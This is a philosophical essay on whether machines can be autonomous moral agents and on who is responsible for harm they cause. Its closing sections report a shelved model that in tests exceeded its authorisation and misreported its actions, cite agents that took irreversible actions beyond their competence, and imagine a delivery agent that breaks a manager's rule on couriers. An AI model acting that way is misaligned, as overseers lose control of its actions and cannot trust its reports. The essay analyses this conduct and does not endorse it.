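Even a perfect measure of a machine's autonomy would leave open whether anyone could sensibly call its acts right or wrong. Cardoso and Pereira's account of autonomy suggests a short argument that people sometimes could:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous.
2. Autonomy comes in degrees and does not require free will.
3. Some machines are autonomous to some degree.
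4. So some machines are moral agents to some degree.

This argument is invalid because it treats a necessary condition as if it were sufficient. Doctors must be able to read, and reading ability comes in degrees, but a seven-year-old who can read a little is not a doctor to any degree. Moral agency may likewise require something besides autonomy, and machines may lack it entirely.

A machine with a little of everything that moral agency requires might still not be a moral agent. Water at 60°C has some of the heat it needs to boil, but it is not partly boiling. The argument therefore needs two more premises. The first is that some machines have the other things moral agency requires, which must be specified. The second is that a being with a small amount of all these things is a moral agent to a small degree. "Autonomy" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. The claim that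 moral agents must be autonomous is most plausible if autonomy means acting on one's own reasons, but the claim that machines are autonomous is easiest to accept if it means only operational autonomy.

### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these difficulties by asking much less of a moral agent. They define an agent by three criteria:

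- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than acting on one's own reasons. Even a switch that flips at every step has it.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes represents a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the move it represents. After each game, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made if it lost, doubles them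 if it drew and quadruples them if it won, and eventually Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn. Over a long series of games, an observer can see its play improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. But an observer who can also see the beads finds that one fixed rule governs every change, so at that level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

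Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a camera in a hospital. Both respond to patients, make unprompted decisions and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

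They use a threshold to judge whether such an agent is good or evil. Let *f* be a number calculated from the observed features, and *T* a tolerance that people agree on in advance. The agent is morally good if *f* never exceeds *T*, and evil if one of its actions takes *f* above *T*.

Suppose the grocery robot learns from near misses, and an observer records its movements and every time a pedestrian has to jump out of its way. The robot is interactive because it brakes for people and they step around it. It is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense because it can start moving once its planner has finished, without a new outside signal. It is adaptive because it learns to drive more slowly at crossings where people have had to jump. Since it can also injure people, it is a moral agent at this level of abstraction.

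Let *f* be the percentage of the robot's last 500 crossings at which somebody had to jump, and let the tolerance *T* be 1. In March people jump at three crossings, so *f* is 0.6 and the robot is good. In April a school opens on its route, people jump at eight crossings, and *f* rises to 1.6, which makes the robot evil. By May it has learned to slow down outside the school, and *f* falls to 0.4. Taken strictly, the definition still classes the robot as evil because *f* once exceeded *T*.

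If the robot injures a child in April, Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable but not responsible. An agent is accountable for a morally good or evil effect if it is the source of that effect. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, which are states about something, such as beliefs and intentions. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying not to, so Floridi and Sanders consider him the source of these evils but not responsible for them. They also count search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, although the search is only a game to the dogs. They agree that it would be ridiculous to scold a program. Instead, people could modify an accountable machine, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup.

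This definition makes the argument from autonomy to moral agency much easier to complete, but its conclusion much weaker. We can call a dog's rescue good because of its outcome without crediting the dog with doing the right thing. By this definition, the grocery robot became evil in April because a school opened, although an outside event like that does not usually make anyone evil. Oddly, a robot that never learned from its near misses would not be an agent, and so not a moral agent, even if it injured more people.

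The hospital camera also does not record facts that people would want to know before judging H. A nurse who misread a label did something very different from a nurse who poisoned a patient for money, though the two might look the same on film. Floridi and Sanders reply that this difference affects only responsibility. But judging whether an agent acted rightly or wrongly usually depends on it too, so their accountable machines are not moral agents in the ordinary sense.

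Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", a term that would preserve much of the practical advantage Floridi and Sanders claim for their view. Large teams build software partly from components that other people wrote, so it can be hard to find one person who caused a fault. Investigators can still identify the program as the source of the harm and correct it without calling it a moral agent.

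### Whether moral agents must be conscious

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from the more usual requirements of free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He divides the second into four abilities. A moral agent must:

- understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it;
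- identify the facts that make a principle relevant;
- apply the principle correctly to clear cases.

This list does not include consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that free choice and moral knowledge both require it. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies by imagining a robot with every sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. The robot could still store information and use it in reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. Semler argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency needs: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

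The argument about action is that if beliefs, desires and intentions can cause actions without feelings, a being without feelings might be able to act on them. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack her passport for Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, even if some of their mental states have no particular feeling. A critic could say that a state counts as a belief only because it belongs to a mind that is sometimes conscious. Semler's stronger argument against this critic is that none of the most popular theories of belief, including functionalism, requires consciousness.

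A further problem is whether a machine without feelings can understand moral concepts. A woman blind from birth can know that drivers must stop at a red light, and can blame a driver who doesn't, without knowing what red looks like. A machine might similarly learn which actions cause pain and that it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason. But the colour of the light matters only because of a convention, whereas pain seems to matter because of how it feels. A machine without feelings might therefore know that torture is wrong without fully understanding why. Partial moral agency may not require full understanding, though, since young children don't have it either.

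In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) makes a different argument, based on how people use the concept of moral agency. People competently decide which beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. An obvious objection is that people do know that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-human beings, whose consciousness is much harder to establish.

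The restricted argument seems weaker. Judges can use the concept of murder competently even though it depends on intentions that nobody can observe directly, so people may be able to use a concept competently even when its conditions are hard to check. People also disagree widely about which non-human beings are moral agents, which makes it less certain that they apply the concept of moral agency competently. Companies might be a better example, since many philosophers treat them as moral agents without thinking that they are conscious. But as Semler acknowledges, companies have conscious members, who may be what makes a company a moral agent.

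Himma's requirement is therefore plausible but unproven. Someone who accepts it can reject the argument from autonomy immediately, but someone who doesn't must still show that a machine can act for moral reasons.

### Responding to moral reasons

Floridi and Sanders do not think a moral agent needs intentional states, partly because no outsider can be sure of having access to them. Gudmunsen thinks moral agents do need them, but that many artificial agents already have them. Theorists often attribute intentional states to companies because of how they function. If a company can believe that a rival will cut its prices, then perhaps the grocery robot can believe a street is closed when its stored map makes it choose a different street.

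Responding to moral reasons is harder for a machine. Suppose the grocery robot never parks on wheelchair ramps because its cost table gives them a high penalty. It does what a moral reason requires, but this doesn't show that it responds to the reason. If builders close a ramp and lay planks beside it, the robot may park on the planks. A machine that responded to the reason would leave the planks clear because somebody might need them to enter the building.

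Gudmunsen argues that artificial systems are not normally moral agents, because they cannot be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. A machine might make correct moral judgements by relying on people's, but it would then be deferring to them. Designed systems also generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design might avoid this problem. Gudmunsen therefore recommends letting artificial agents evolve into moral agents, as humans did.

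Evolution alone might produce an agent with standards that nobody designed, but those standards need not be moral. In one of the simulated populations, selection favoured intention recognisers that exploited generous partners. An evolved agent also has no more say in its first values than a designed one. The ability to examine and revise one's values seems to matter more than where they came from, as the woman who grew up in a strict sect illustrates. Children defer to their parents about right and wrong before they learn to question them. A designed machine that learned to question its designers in the same way, and could support its objections with moral reasons, would satisfy both of Gudmunsen's requirements fairly well.

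### Whose intentions a machine carries out

Deborah Johnson thinks that computers cannot be moral agents, however sophisticated they become. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
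3. The internal states cause this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a being that it can help or harm.

A computer can meet the last four conditions. For example, a change inside it may send a signal that turns off a patient's life-support machine. But Johnson thinks it cannot meet the first, because an intention to act arises from an agent's freedom, which computers lack.

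Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks, which are morally neutral, because people design and use computers for a purpose, so human intentions shape what computers do. When a shop assistant sends out the grocery robot, her intention, the engineers' intentions and the robot's own capacities all contribute to the delivery. Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user. She also rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine from the people who design and use it, as the one in the hospital camera example does.

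Her appeal to freedom will not persuade anyone who accepts Cardoso and Pereira's separation of autonomy from free will. The claim that a machine's intentions come from other people does not depend on free will, but it proves less than it seems to, because an agent that can examine and revise a goal can make that goal its own, no matter who supplied it.

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, take a position between calling computers moral agents and treating them as mere tools. A surrogate agent acts on behalf of someone else, as a letting agent does for a landlord. A human surrogate is still a moral agent. If a landlord tells his letting agent to turn away tenants of a certain religion and she obeys, both do wrong, even though the aim was his. People can blame her because she could have recognised that the instruction was wrong and refused it.

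A machine whose intentions come from its makers could therefore still be a moral agent. The grocery robot is not one because it cannot assess the aims its makers gave it. Johnson's conclusion fits this robot, but her argument does not establish it for every possible machine.

### Holding something to account that cannot suffer

Himma's remark about pride and shame suggests another objection. If a machine cannot suffer, no penalty will matter to it, so holding it to account seems pointless. Floridi and Sanders propose penalties, but these do not answer the objection. Both acknowledge that re-engineering a machine to prevent harm is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood.

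Punishment is only one part of holding someone to account. When a hospital investigates a surgeon's mistake, it asks why she made the decision, whether she accepts that it was wrong and what she will do differently. She can answer these questions honestly even if she feels no shame. A machine could also answer for its conduct, rather than just produce a convincing apology, if it could report the considerations that actually led to its choice, judge that they were bad reasons, and change how it decides.

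This kind of accountability would have limits. The machine could not repay a victim with its own money unless the law let it own money, and punishing it would not give the victim the satisfaction of knowing that it suffered. One might also object that a being cannot really accept that it was wrong if nothing matters to it. This objection is serious, but it concerns whether the machine understands moral reasons, which returns the argument to consciousness. A machine's inability to suffer does not by itself make every demand that it answer for its actions pointless.

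### A moral agent that nobody can wrong

If a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent, people might owe it nothing. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) arrive at this possibility by distinguishing three kinds of agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*.

Basic agency is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, which even a bacterium has. Autonomous agency also requires the agent to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and reflect on its values and change them. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too poor for him to direct his own life. Formosa and colleagues also require attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust for autonomy. They use the usual definition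 of moral agency, under which a bear that steals food from campers is a conscious agent but not a moral agent.

Formosa and colleagues then use four levels of artificial moral agent from the philosopher James Moor, which they partly illustrate with toasters:

- An *ethical impact agent* has effects that matter morally, like a toaster that burns someone's hand.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has moral aims built into its design, like a toaster with a light that warns when it is too hot to touch.
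- An *explicit ethical agent* acts on moral principles, like an imaginary toaster that turns on the light because it has worked out that it has a duty to warn people.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

They suggest that an explicit ethical agent could be a limited moral agent without being conscious. It would have to identify relevant moral considerations, weigh conflicting principles and reach well-grounded decisions in many kinds of new situations. The imaginary toaster would be too limited, because it can only make toast and operate a light. They think the most promising design would combine learning from experience with general ethical principles that guide what the machine learns.

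Such a machine would not be a moral patient, because they think a moral patient must be able to register consciously that something has advanced or frustrated its interests, and a machine with no consciousness could not do this. This awareness need not involve pleasure or pain. They imagine a "philosophical Vulcan" who feels neither but is still consciously aware when something frustrates its interests. People might still have practical reasons to treat the machine well, or might do so as a precaution in case it was conscious after all.

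Many philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders thought that an agent that could not even in principle be a patient would resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world without being affected by it. But the world can affect a machine, as when a vandal dents the grocery robot. Whether the vandal wrongs the robot or only its owner is a separate question.

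Formosa and colleagues make a good case that a moral agent is not automatically a moral patient. They do less to show that a limited moral agent could exist without consciousness. They say that such a machine would deliberate morally "or at least appear" to, and the difference matters because an imitation of moral deliberation might not influence the machine's actions at all. Their conclusion is also conditional, since they say they are exploring what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, not arguing that it doesn't.

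It is also unclear how much autonomy their limited moral agent would have. A machine might weigh moral principles well without having self-respect or setting its own goals. If it were still a moral agent, moral agency would require considerably less than their full autonomous agency. This would help the argument from autonomy, since a machine would not have to be as autonomous as an adult to be a limited moral agent.

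### What partial moral agency would mean

Calling something a partial moral agent has little practical meaning unless it affects how people respond when the thing does harm. Perhaps they should blame it less than they would blame an adult for the same act. Parents blame a six-year-old mildly for hitting her brother, and this works because she can already respond to blame. It is hard to see how mild blame could work on a machine that cannot respond to blame at all.

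Another possibility is to blame the machine for only some kinds of conduct. People already divide responsibility this way. A family may hold a fifteen-year-old responsible for keeping a promise to feed the neighbour's cat, but not for failing to notice that the neighbour is being defrauded. A machine might understand what is wrong with breaking a promise but not what is wrong with reading someone's letters. If it promised to deliver medicine by noon and broke the promise for no good reason, people could ask it to answer for that, but they would not ask it to answer for photographing a letter on the customer's doormat.

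This version suits machines better, because they often do well in one area and badly in another, and it fits the idea that autonomy depends on context. But moral problems rarely stay within one area. A robot that understands promises about delivery times may find an injured man on its route, and keeping its promise would then be wrong. A machine that could not recognise such exceptions would not fully understand promises either. Formosa and colleagues therefore have good reason to require competence in a wide range of new situations. No obvious point marks when the range is wide enough, so people will have to choose a threshold to suit the purpose, as with autonomy profiles.

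The remaining possibility is not to blame the machine at all. People could still say that it caused a serious harm, investigate how it made its decision, and repair it or take it off the streets. On this view the machine is a moral factor or, in Johnson's phrase, a "moral entity", and the concept of partial moral agency adds nothing. This seems right for the grocery robot, because it can't assess its own aims or give moral reasons for what it does, so even a small amount of blame would have no basis.

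Partial moral agency would make a practical difference only if a machine could recognise moral reasons, act on them and revise its conduct when shown that it was wrong. Blaming the machine would then be useful, at least as a demand that it explain itself and change. A slightly higher score for inner history or self-generation would not make blame useful. The argument from autonomy therefore depends much more on reflective revision than on Boden's other two dimensions, and it also requires moral understanding.

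### Whether makers and users could escape responsibility

If people accept that a machine is a moral agent, the company that made it may try to blame it. After the grocery robot hits a cyclist, the company could say that the robot made its own decision, and the shop could say that it only typed in an address. Floridi and Sanders hold that people who create artificial agents have responsibilities as creators. Their view might still seem to encourage shifting the blame, because they consider it an advantage that people can stop looking for a responsible individual whenever something bad happens.

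Responsibility is not usually a fixed amount to be shared out, though the excuse assumes it is. If two men push a parked car off a cliff, each is fully to blame. If a doctor orders a dose that a nurse knows to be fatal and she gives it, her guilt does not reduce his. In the same way, a robot could be partly responsible for a collision without making the company any less responsible for a badly designed cost table.

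Compensation is different because it comes in a fixed amount. Suppose a court awards the cyclist £10,000 and assigns 30 per cent of the liability to the robot. Unless somebody has to pay on the robot's behalf, the cyclist loses £3,000. Even people who think a robot can be a moral agent therefore have good reason to keep the financial liability with its makers and users.

Shared responsibility is harder to assign when nobody has clearly done anything wrong. Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* considers harms that networks of people, programs and mixed groups cause together. When the harm is the sum of several people's wrongs, dividing the blame may be difficult in practice, but it isn't puzzling in principle. In other cases, each contribution is harmless by itself. For example, a mapping company updates its maps once a month, a shop starts evening deliveries, and a manufacturer slightly raises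 its robots' top speed. Together, these changes lead to a collision on a dark street. Floridi proposes that, by default, every agent that helped to cause the harm should be fully responsible, whether or not it intended harm. This is closer to strict liability, under which a company must pay for damage even if it was not at fault, than to moral blame. The proposal's main advantage is that it gives everyone in the network a reason to prevent the next accident.

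Learning machines make the excuse more tempting, because their makers may not foresee what the machines will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame. Porter also treats unforeseen harms as a challenge to the common-sense view that people are responsible for what such systems do. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. A company that releases a robot onto a busy street, knowing that it may learn unexpected behaviour, has chosen to expose pedestrians to that risk.

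The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that responsibility can be forward-looking as well as backward-looking. An inquiry may find that nobody was at fault for the first collision outside the new school, because nobody could reasonably have expected it, but still decide who must now change the robot's route or lower its speed. The engineers can be responsible for making this change even if they do not deserve blame for the collision.

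*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises the question of whether a machine that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. Something similar happens as children grow up. Parents are much less responsible for a burglary their daughter commits at forty than for a window she breaks at six. An independent adult can take over responsibility that once belonged to someone else, so one agent's becoming responsible sometimes reduces the responsibility of another.

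However, the parents' responsibility declines because their daughter has become able to understand what she does, change her ways and answer for her acts, not merely because her behaviour has become harder to predict. If unpredictability were enough, parents would be less responsible for an unruly toddler than for a placid one. A robot that rewrites its own program but cannot answer for the results is more like the unruly toddler, so its makers should supervise it more closely.

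## How current AI agents fare and how people judge them

Language-model agents can at least discuss their own conduct, which the grocery robot cannot. Each is built around a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the model as the agent's core for reasoning and decision-making. Other software gives the model a memory and tools, such as a web browser or an email program. Suppose a shop uses an agent to run its deliveries, and the manager types "Get this morning's orders out by noon". The model writes a plan and then a command to look up the orders. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until it reports that it has finished.

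### A disputed autonomy profile

The delivery agent does well on inner history. If a courier firm fails to arrive at nine, the agent may avoid that firm at eleven, because the failure is in its record of the task. Training also affects every response, because it set the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model continues any text.

It is less clear that this past is the agent's own. A thousand shops may run copies of the same model, all with the same training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent's actions to depend on its "accessible history", meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual system. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that designs with added memory showed how they might become agents. An agent that keeps notes on its couriers from month to month comes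 closer to this condition than a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh. But if the manager deleted the notes, the agent would lose most of the past that distinguishes it from the other copies.

Self-generation is harder to rate. A language model resembles the robot with an evolved controller because nobody writes its tendencies by hand. However, developers choose the training text and reward the kinds of answers they want, so they shape those tendencies more deliberately than the researchers who evolved the robot did. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

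*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that, over 18 runs without a task, agents followed stable patterns of behaviour that differed from model to model. None of them tried to escape or asked for more capabilities. The paper attributes the patterns to training on human writing, not to self-awareness. The behaviour could still be self-generated, because developers who train a model on human writing don't decide what it will do without a task. But it could also be an unplanned by-product of their choices. A medium rating for self-generation seems fair, though someone who regards training as imposed could defend a low one, and someone who compares it to evolution could defend a high one.

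The agent's capacity for reflective revision is also mixed. It can criticise its plan in writing and replace it, which neither the evolved robot nor the knight can do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes three ways to adapt: through context, by changing the rule that links situations to actions, and by reflecting on how to change that rule. Most agents can reflect in text but usually cannot alter their own parameters. If the delivery agent concludes that it has been too impatient with couriers, that conclusion affects its behaviour only while it stays in the record or the notes. A person cannot rewire her brain at will either, but she can change her temperament by practising patience for years.

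Reflection also requires some knowledge of one's limits. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email and manage files by themselves, but they took irreversible actions that affected users without recognising that they had exceeded their competence. So reflective revision also rates about medium.

The delivery agent's ratings of high, medium and medium place it above the robot knight. It cannot be ranked against the evolved robot, which is higher on self-generation. If training counted as self-organisation, as evolution does, the agent would rank above both robots.

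An agent that scores low on one list of dimensions can score high on another. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) measures agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. An agent that kept a goal whatever it learned would score high on rigidity and persistence but low on reflective revision. A regulator who made agents less rigid might therefore reduce their agency as the paper measures it, while making them more autonomous in Boden's sense.

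### The case against genuine autonomy

Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy and even basic agency, which the researchers attribute to bacteria. They argue that these systems pursue pre-programmed objectives, respond mechanically to prompts, do not learn from experience as it happens, and cannot examine their own values. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) describes critics who similarly say that systems based on language models do not make long-term plans of their own and have no goals apart from their prompts.

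Some of these reasons fit the agents of 2026 poorly. The delivery agent changes couriers because of what happened that morning, so it adapts to experience even though its parameters stay the same. Its developers programmed a training objective, but the goal of getting groceries out by noon came from the manager. Formosa and colleagues could reply that somebody else still supplied the goal, but a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either.

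The claim about values is more persuasive. The delivery agent can write an essay against punctuality, but writing it does not change the tendencies the agent acquired in training. Whether the agent can reject a value in a way that changes its conduct is an empirical question, and even a well-written essay is poor evidence that it can.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers a more general argument:

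1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take actions as one's own.
3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

People don't blame someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure, because she has not committed herself to anything. Keshet compares a language model's output to a thermometer reading. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it.

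The paper's title refers to how models produce text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet is right that this randomness is not choice, but developers can also set the software to always pick the most probable token. If an agent with that setting still makes no choices, the reason must lie in how it calculates the probabilities, not in the randomness.

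Keshet argues that this calculation tracks statistical patterns instead of reasons. On this view, even "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps and compare several possible answers, select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score, without recognising anything as a reason. But a statistical description and a description in terms of reasons might both be true, just as causes and reasons can both explain a person's decision. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good reply to someone who considers only behaviour, but a functionalist also considers how the system's inner states interact.

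Keshet also draws on the "symbol grounding problem", which asks how symbols can mean anything to a system that knows them only through other symbols. In Keshet's view, models that process images or sound still rely too heavily on text and sometimes describe things that are not there. An agent with tools has a further kind of contact with the world. If a courier is listed as free in the delivery agent's notes but the booking fails, the agent has to change its plan. This may not be enough to make the notes mean anything to the agent, but it makes the agent less like a thermometer, which does not respond to its own errors.

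Keshet's most testable point is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. If so, it is hard to see how it could be committed to either. Researchers could show an agent both statements, ask which it accepts, and check whether its answer affects which promises it keeps over the following weeks.

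### The case for free will in machines

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) ran something like the first half of this test. (This is not the Porter who rated the self-driving car and the care robot.) The experiment gave a language model moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure, and prompted it to reconsider. The model adjusted its judgements and addressed inconsistencies when they came up. Morgan Porter takes this responsiveness to reasons as evidence of compatibilist free will.

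The evidence is fairly weak. A model trained on human conversation can be expected to correct an inconsistency when a prompt points it out, whether or not it holds the view it is correcting. The paper also attributes "psychological discomfort" to models that detect inconsistencies, but the models' answers cannot establish this.

List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a more careful position. List thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

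- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List judges whether a system, including a machine, meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent of this kind. For example, economists explain what people buy by assuming that shoppers compare options and choose among them, and the success of these explanations is evidence that shoppers really do.

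The second condition seems to exclude anything that runs on a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the delivery agent wants the groceries to arrive by noon and believes that a van and a bicycle courier are both available. That goal and belief leave both options open, even if the complete state of its circuits permits only one.

Causal control requires that the agent would not have sent the bicycle if it had not believed that the van had broken down. It also requires that the agent would still have sent the bicycle if it had held that belief in slightly different circumstances, such as after a differently worded order. If rewording the order makes the agent send the van instead, the belief doesn't control the action. Whether language models have stable beliefs is therefore largely an empirical matter, as List points out. He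 cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found internal representations of places and times that stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompts. This is some evidence of states that work like beliefs about geography and history, but it is not evidence about commitments.

A likely objection is that these conditions would give free will to thermostats and chess computers. List answers that we should not attribute free will to them, because we can explain both just as well without mentioning choice. List treats a good explanation in terms of choice as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. Free will on this view does not depend on how clever the observers are, though List's answer could seem to imply that it does. If someone found a simpler explanation that left out choice, the system would not lose its free will, because people would have been wrong to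 attribute it in the first place.

List provides a framework but does not try to settle whether any current system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses the same three conditions and concludes that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". Martela argues that a model with memory, planning and execution units can set its own goals, break them into plans, and refine its tactics using feedback. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela adds that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct AI how to behave, and so need to know enough moral philosophy. That advice implies that these agents depend heavily on other people's values, even if they have free will.

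Martela and Keshet disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by "free will". Keshet requires an agent to regard its actions as its own and stand by them. List's conditions don't require this, and List thinks great apes probably meet them. An agent could have free will in List's sense without ever questioning a goal. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and moral thinking.

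Cardoso and Pereira left free will out of their definition of autonomy because it seemed too demanding. But List's version of free will is less demanding than autonomy, if autonomy requires an agent to be able to revise its goals. So even if Martela is right about free will, language-model agents may still not act on their own reasons.

### The model that went beyond its permissions

An agent that ignores the limits people set for it might seem autonomous. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and that in some tests it failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't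 quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Such behaviour can have several explanations. In an imagined case, the manager allows the delivery agent to book couriers from one firm only. That firm has no vans left, so the agent books a courier from another firm, and the groceries arrive by noon. The agent may have acted autonomously, by considering the manager's limit and rejecting it for a reason. It may instead have had a badly specified goal, because its training rewarded finished deliveries too strongly and respect for limits too weakly. Or it may have misread the limit, perhaps taking the firm's name as a suggestion.

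The manager could test these explanations by varying the situation. If the agent stops using other firms once she states the rule more clearly, it had probably misread the rule. If it repeats the rule correctly but breaks it whenever a delivery would otherwise be late, its training probably gave too much weight to finishing. But suppose it breaks the rule only when a customer urgently needs medicine, because it has worked out that the rule exists to save money and that she would not want to save money by delaying the medicine. If it also tells her what it has done, this would be much better evidence that it was acting on its own reasons.

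The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra fit the second explanation best. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete). Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A model that learned to persist might well have learned to persist past limits too. This is not certain, because OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause, and the explanation may differ from one test to another.

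Such a model has more autonomy in the engineering sense, because it does more without asking anyone, but that is different from having its own reasons. A clerk who spends company money without permission may have thought hard about the rule or may never have read it. Staying within scope does not show a lack of autonomy either, as the example of the nurse who takes instructions from doctors illustrates.

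The inaccurate reports matter for Cardoso and Pereira's suggested fourth dimension, the ability to give one's reasons. A false report does not rule out autonomy, since autonomous people sometimes lie about what they have done. But if an agent cannot be trusted to say which actions it took, investigators have little reason to trust its account of why it took them, so its explanations are much less useful as evidence.

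### Autonomy as a setting

Some researchers treat an agent's autonomy as something that its designers choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They distinguish five levels by the user's role, and illustrate them with a request for research on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

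1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
4. **Approver.** The user's main role is to approve what the agent proposes.
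5. **Observer.** The user only watches.

An agent can have the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. A very capable agent has a low level if its designers require it to consult the user before each action, while a much less capable agent may work alone on a simple task. Designers can therefore match the level to the situation. An agent for someone learning a language might stay at a low level, because a complete translation would deprive her of practice. Ranisch and Salloch similarly want the amount of human oversight in medicine to depend on the risks and on what the technology can do (*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, 2026).

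Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that can browse the web, write documents and run code has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback. Developers can therefore limit an agent by taking away its tools or by making it ask for feedback more often.

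The user in this scheme can also be another AI. If one program asks the delivery agent to send out the groceries and then approves every booking, the agent is low on the scale even though no person is involved. The two programs together would be highly autonomous by the usual engineering definition, which is based on how little humans intervene.

This appears to conflict with the idea that autonomy is emergent, but the conflict mostly disappears once we separate two meanings of "autonomy". Feng and colleagues describe how much an agent may do without its user, while Cardoso and Pereira describe what the agent's organisation enables it to do. A designer can move an agent from the third level to the fourth by changing its instructions and interface, but cannot give it the capacity to reflect on its values by relabelling it. A thermostat could operate at the fifth level, while an agent capable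 of deep reflection could be kept at the first, like the thoughtful prisoner who is autonomous but not free.

But the two are not completely independent. Designers can set a level reliably only if the agent keeps to it, and whether it does depends on what it learned in training. An agent meant to consult its user may carry on without asking, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests. It would then be behaving like an agent at the fifth level, although it was designed for the third.

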